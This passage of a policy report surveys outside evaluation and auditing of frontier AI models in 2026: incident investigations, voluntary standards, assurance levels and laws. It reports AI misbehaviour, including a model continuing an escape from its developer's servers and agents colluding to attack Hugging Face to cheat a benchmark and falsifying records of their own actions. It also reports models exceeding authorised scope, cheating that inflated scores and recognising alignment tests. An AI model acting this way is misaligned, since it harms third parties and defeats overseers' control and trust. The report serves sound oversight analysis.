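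When Anthropic published the system card, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It inferred from similar scenarios in its own tests that the final model would behave roughly like other models already in use. That inference is reasonable for obedience to harmful instructions, which Anthropic had tested before and after the changes. It is weaker for scheming, because Anthropic found that the final model would generally continue an escape from the company's servers if it believed one was already under way. Anthropic had trained against this only very late, and relied on its security and on such attempts being rare.

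Apollo's effect on the retraining is hard to establish. Its findings largely matched what Anthropic had already seen in the same checkpoint, so Anthropic might have made the same changes anyway. Outside confirmation could still have made the problem seem more urgent.

Apollo's advice against release concerned an earlier version of Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic did not go against it by releasing the later one. Anthropic's stronger claim, that it had dealt with the danger Apollo found, needed a retest to support it. Apollo had also advised against using the earlier version internally, and Anthropic did not say in its reply whether its staff had stopped using it.

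### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing case

No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of an outside evaluation. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October 2026 release. OpenAI's own tests, rather than an outside evaluation, had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

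The reported reason for shelving the later model was internal, and the model AISI had tested was the earlier one, GPT-6 Astra. Readers could easily credit AISI with the decision because it published its findings on Astra's unrequested attacks on 28 September, the day the Wall Street Journal's report appeared, and both the findings and the report concerned models exceeding their limits.

A developer might also postpone an unannounced launch after reading an evaluator's draft, and outsiders would probably never learn of it. The lack of public cases therefore suggests that evaluators can't point to a delay they caused, but it is weaker evidence that they have never caused one.

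### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm was done before any outside evaluator became involved. On 29 July, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
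- Did they work together?
- Did the test they were taking, a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. In July, METR had proposed questions like the other six. The Decoder reported a list of the access METR had called necessary for a thorough investigation, and the team got only some of it.

| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What the team had at OpenAI |
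|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board in the main week |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar episodes | Outside the agreed scope |
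| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to find the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI told the team that its own researchers could not use the internal model either. It gave the team free model use worth roughly $400,000 for the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring software worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but believed it would help the group cheat. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small trials.

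The benchmark had contributed to the agents' behavior. Its creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to attack in the way the instructions required, which encouraged the agents to look for ways to cheat. This explains only part of what happened, and the agreed scope did not include how training had produced agents willing to go so far.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught several errors in the analysis, expected that they had missed others, and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them.

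It is difficult to say where the team disagreed with OpenAI's account, because the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking it was outside the team's remit. Where the team could compare its evidence with OpenAI's claims, the two sometimes agreed. For example, OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through one internal system, and the team's evidence was consistent with this.

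The clearest difference is that the outside investigation did not cover two things OpenAI had said publicly: that agents had used such message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI had chosen the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The outside team substantially revised and expanded its report after receiving a broader set.

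OpenAI had started to change its practices before that report appeared on 26 August. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The report can't have caused this pause, but the team was already at work and may have shared its concerns by then. OpenAI did draw partly on the team's work for its own report.

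The team did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes, so its findings are not evidence that those fixes will prevent another attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that better security controls alone would not be enough as agents become more capable.

### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026 METR signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents in its partner's cyber tests. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR therefore has more freedom than the team at OpenAI had to look for a wider pattern.

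The inquiry had an effect before METR reported anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. This is stronger evidence of influence than most company statements, because Anthropic described how preparing for METR led to the discovery, which was embarrassing for the company.

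Anthropic also corrected its earlier explanation. On 30 July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real internet was part of a simulation. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

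Anthropic concluded that its claims about what its models believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the models had written. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. The change shows that a company's first account can be unreliable even when it discloses an incident voluntarily. Anthropic made the correction itself, and it is unknown whether METR played any part.

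METR could usefully test the new explanation, particularly because Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Anthropic reported that newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But it was unsure how well the simulations predicted behaviour on real systems.

By 23 November, METR had listed no report on the incidents among its updates, although the initial eight weeks were over or nearly over. The Indian Express noted that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research was a separate project.

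## Standards and laws that set the terms

METR and Anthropic negotiated the terms of that inquiry themselves, as the parties to nearly every external evaluation have done. Since 2025, developers, evaluators and governments have published advice on what such terms should be, and lawmakers have begun to turn some of it into legal duties. The advice is most detailed on how to run a test and much less detailed on whether the evaluator may publish the result, which developers and evaluators have argued about most.

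### Voluntary standards

Developers wrote the earliest of these documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that developers give to outsiders. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or add skills and staff that the developer lacks, as when a biologist designs a test for the company's internal use. The third job is closer to consulting than to independent checking, so readers of a system card need to know which job an outside assessor did.

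Under this approach, the developer makes most of the decisions. It chooses when to involve outsiders and how deeply, and gives them "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting its training data and model weights. An evaluator often can't tell what it needs until it has seen some of the evidence, as the team investigating the Hugging Face attack found. The Frontier Model Forum presented its report as an account of current practice, not a standard, and set no rules on conflicts of interest or publication.

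*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) asked for far more. Brundage used to be OpenAI's policy chief, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, though not all of them endorse every claim. Several of these organisations could gain work from the audits the paper recommends.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see internal documents and interview staff, with more access where the public needs more certainty. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do. They also say that lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, that audit firms should not depend heavily on one client, and that people should wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Under their proposal, boards, and sometimes regulators, would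 get the full report, while the public could get a summary or a redacted version.

The paper also describes the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosing financial dependence helps readers but doesn't remove it.

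OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, deals almost entirely with method. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which of three claims a test supports: that a model has a capability, that its safeguards hold, or that it beats another model under the same conditions. The harness depends on the claim. A capability test needs the strongest set-up a skilled user might build, while a comparison needs fixed tasks, scoring and budget, with either a shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance.

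OpenAI gave examples of why evaluators should also report their checks on a score. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, but those answers alone would have been too reassuring. In 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples.

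This is good advice, but OpenAI did not follow it consistently. Its September results table for GPT-6 Astra compared scores from different ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. The playbook also makes disclosure subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". An evaluator that needs OpenAI's approval to publish, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, can describe its methods as fully as OpenAI recommends only if OpenAI agrees.

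Governments published their own guidance on 24 July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The testing institutes of nine countries and the European Union wrote the guidance. They work together in a network that includes the British and American centres. The AI Security Institute expects that agreement among the institutes will make evaluations easier to compare.

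The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is the most practical of the documents. It warns evaluators not to adjust their instructions to the model using the same questions that produce the final score, since they could keep rewording until the score rose. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final score. On a 100-question benchmark, that leaves only 20 to 30 questions for the score, so a model that answers half correctly would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. Evaluators using small benchmarks therefore usually have to choose between careful elicitation and a precise score.

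The institutes limited this guidance to existing tests that software can score. They left out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Most of the disputes of 2026 concerned one of these omitted areas. The guidance covers a benchmark like FrontierMath but not AISI's cyber ranges or its study of Astra's unrequested attacks.

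| Document | Written by | Access | Independence | Disclosure of method | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum report, August 2025 | Developers' industry body | The minimum necessary | Independent judgement; no rules on money | Clear documentation of methods and full results | Not covered |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Researchers, many from evaluators | Deep, and deeper at higher levels of assurance | Limits on shares, revenue from one client and job moves | Standard report giving scope, level of assurance and reasoning | Summary or redacted version for the public |
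| OpenAI playbook, May 2026 | A developer | Guidance on elicitation; reasoning records where needed | Not covered | Claim, harness, budget and validity checks, subject to confidentiality | Not covered |
| Government institutes' guidance, July 2026 | Institutes of nine countries and the EU | Not covered | Not covered | Settings, model version, full logs and uncertainty | Not covered |

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a related series, calls for evaluators to share enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. The network's members had also agreed that evaluations should be, in the AI Security Institute's words, "transparent and, in principle, repeatable". Before a model's release, nobody can repeat a test without the developer's permission, so in practice the developer decides how far evaluators can meet either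 aim.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. A high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Charnock and colleagues proposed a separate scale for the EU Code, AL1 to AL3, which covers only what an evaluator may see and for how long.

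| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | An API, several versions of the model, raw reasoning, some internal information | Skills that need expert elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, training and test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in anything it did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
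| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of chips and buildings, several independent teams | Wholly new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system and takes most of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first examples. METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol also fits this level.

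A typical pre-release evaluation in 2026 belongs at AAL-1 or slightly below it. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which is at the short end for this level, and the British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is too few. Conclusions at AAL-1 also go out of date quickly, because a new tool or a changed filter can alter what a model does for its users.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests, compares written policies with what staff do, and checks that customers are using the same model it examined. Brundage and colleagues expected this to become possible in early to mid-2026.

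METR's 11-week review at Anthropic came closest among the finished projects, but it looked at only one question, and Anthropic withheld some relevant material. METR's embedded team could reach AAL-2 if it examines enough of the company. AAL-2 also requires a waiting period before people move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, which would have affected the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the review.

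No evaluation in 2026 came near AAL-3. An auditor at that level could examine any system or decision without an invitation, and could not be funded by the company. It would account for the company's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon, but called it very difficult at present.

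Under AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company may be trying to cheat. They would inspect buildings without warning, test chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues took the idea partly from arms control, and thought countries such as the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. They considered it infeasible at the beginning of 2026 but thought it might become feasible in late 2027.

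The scale's main drawback is that it combines access, time, scope and independence in one number. METR's review of Anthropic had roughly AAL-2 access but covered only a small part of what an AAL-2 audit should. A company could advertise such a review as "AAL-2" and leave customers thinking someone had checked all its safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an audit is correct about the part it examined but people wrongly apply it to the whole company. In the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, so even a flawless audit of the products OpenAI was selling would have missed most of the danger.

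### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. The AI Act does not explicitly require audits of how companies evaluate their models, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) noted. But under the Code of Practice, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" should give external evaluators free access. A developer that signs the Code picks its own evaluator. The developer can skip external evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The EU's AI Office receives any report the evaluators produce, but the public may see only a summary.

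Unlike the voluntary Code, the Act is binding, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the evaluation shows a serious enough risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

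In an evaluation ordered by the Commission, unlike any described so far, the developer therefore could not choose the evaluator and would risk a fine by refusing access. The evaluator could report an unwelcome result without worrying that the developer would turn it away next time.

American states rely more on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It lets developers decide whether to hire an outside evaluator. According to Brundage and colleagues, the New York law and California's similar SB 53 cover only some of the risks of misuse and unintended behaviour, while the EU Code covers both categories fully. Neither state law covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

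Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Brundage and colleagues recommend yearly or half-yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as who makes safety decisions, and separate reviews after a new release or a serious incident. If models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold between one annual audit and the next. An audit's findings about the models would probably be out of date after a year, though its findings about the company's procedures might still be accurate.

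Two California bills concern auditors. SB 813 was designed to have the state approve private bodies that would check developers, and AB 1405 to create a state register of AI auditors. A register would let the public see who is doing this work, but it would not give auditors access to a company that refused them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Each company picks its own evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that the pledges left open who would pay evaluators, what they could see and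 whom they would report to.

### Federal bills and an unwritten rule

A federal audit law would probably replace much of this, but as of autumn 2026 Congress was not close to passing one. On 4 June members of the House published a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required twice-yearly audits of leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected.

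Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger one. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act had five original co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, and its duties would vary with the developer's size. Its sponsors want uniform national rules rather than a patchwork of state ones, so federal law could still override state audit laws.

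Under the bill, an independent organisation would have to decide whether a developer's safety measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The government would license these verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, describes the result as a competitive market. Developers would presumably choose among licensed verifiers, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing their licence would give them a reason to be careful, but the government may find out that a verifier was careless only after something has gone wrong.

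Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This gap is serious because a verifier could find that a developer's safeguards were inadequate months before any emergency, and officials might have few ways to act on the finding.

OpenAI supported the bill's audits in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, though it did not endorse the whole bill. Google had called in June for audits of frontier models under government oversight. Support from developers makes a law more likely, but large companies can afford audits more easily than small competitors can.

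When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that no AI bill looked close to becoming law before then. Senators were working on a bipartisan bill that would make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but had not published its text. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency rules would give China the lead in AI.

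Even without such a law, the White House had already held back models. Hashim wrote in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview. Earlier that month, concern about hacking had reportedly also blocked deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable.

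Hashim called this a licensing regime in practice, and thought it better than inaction despite the lack of standards for deciding when a model was safe to release. According to Axios, the delay was partly meant to give officials time to finish building their tests. The decision to delay therefore came before the evaluation and was not a response to it. Without such standards, a developer cannot know what result would satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike. The voluntary review that the government introduced in August did little to fix this because its terms remained unclear.

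### METR's evidence to the Senate

On 30 September, the day after the accord, METR's president, Chris Painter, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on homeland security. According to METR's listing, his written testimony covered the Hugging Face attack, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate later incidents.

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter told senators agents could now do work that takes human experts days. Agents act so fast and so often that people cannot supervise them in detail, and companies use other AI systems to watch them. He asked companies and the federal government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave.

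Several senators supported that request, but the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued instead that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. He treated the attack as a product failure. Andy Kim, a Democrat, said voluntary measures would not protect critical infrastructure. Another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, dismissed the accord's "morally binding" promises because companies could stop keeping them.

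The senators used METR's evidence mainly to show that something had gone wrong, then argued for remedies they already favoured. Hawley could argue for liability from the break-in alone, while Painter's case for disclosure depended more on METR's findings, including how much of the evidence only the company could see. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Liability could also discourage evaluations, a problem the senators did not resolve. If an investigator's report can help someone sue a developer, the developer has a reason not to invite the investigator. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but this would not reassure the company they audit. Lawmakers who want both liability and investigations may need to make investigations compulsory after serious incidents.

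### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Opponents of compulsory audits can point out that the methods are not ready. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make sure a test reveals much about a model outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results become less reliable when researchers move from testing single models to testing groups of agents. Yet the EU Code already requires evaluations to meet standards of external validity, meaning that their results should hold outside the test.

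Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that an AI system can produce different outputs from the same input, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Auditors cannot yet give the certainty that a law requiring a pass or a fail demands. Under such a law, customers, insurers and courts might treat a pass as proof of safety.

A second objection is that too few people can do the work. Business Standard reported that METR's most immediate concern in 2026 was that the number of people able to evaluate frontier models independently was growing too slowly. If a law suddenly required audits of every large developer, companies might hire inexperienced firms that follow a checklist. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing but fear that it could become "a checkbox exercise".

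Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled fund that would collect at least $10 million from each leading company, enough for about ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimated price. But extra money wouldn't immediately increase the number of experts.

Supporters reply that a legal duty would attract people to the field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Few people will start an auditing firm if their only customers can cancel at any time. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors hire specialists for parts of a job, and that an accreditation programme certify their skills.

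The objection about immature methods is also weaker for some audits than for others. METR needed access to the private data, but no new science, to find that Anthropic's August report understated the company's acceleration. An auditor can similarly check whether a company followed its own release rules, left out bad results or tested the same model it later sold. Financial auditors and safety inspectors have long experience with such questions.

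Both mandatory audits and voluntary evaluations can create false assurance. A company can already mention a voluntary outside test in a system card without explaining how little the tester saw. A law could reduce the problem by making auditors state what they examined, what they took on trust and what the company withheld, which would be more useful to readers than a certificate.

The case for requiring access and honest reporting is therefore much stronger than the case for requiring verdicts on safety. Legislators could require access and honest reporting now, and wait for better methods before making a release depend on a pass. The FRONTIER Act goes further and would require verifiers to decide whether catastrophic risk is acceptably low. Verifiers can reasonably judge that for a weak model, but existing tests are least able to support such a judgement for the most capable models, where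 the public most needs one.
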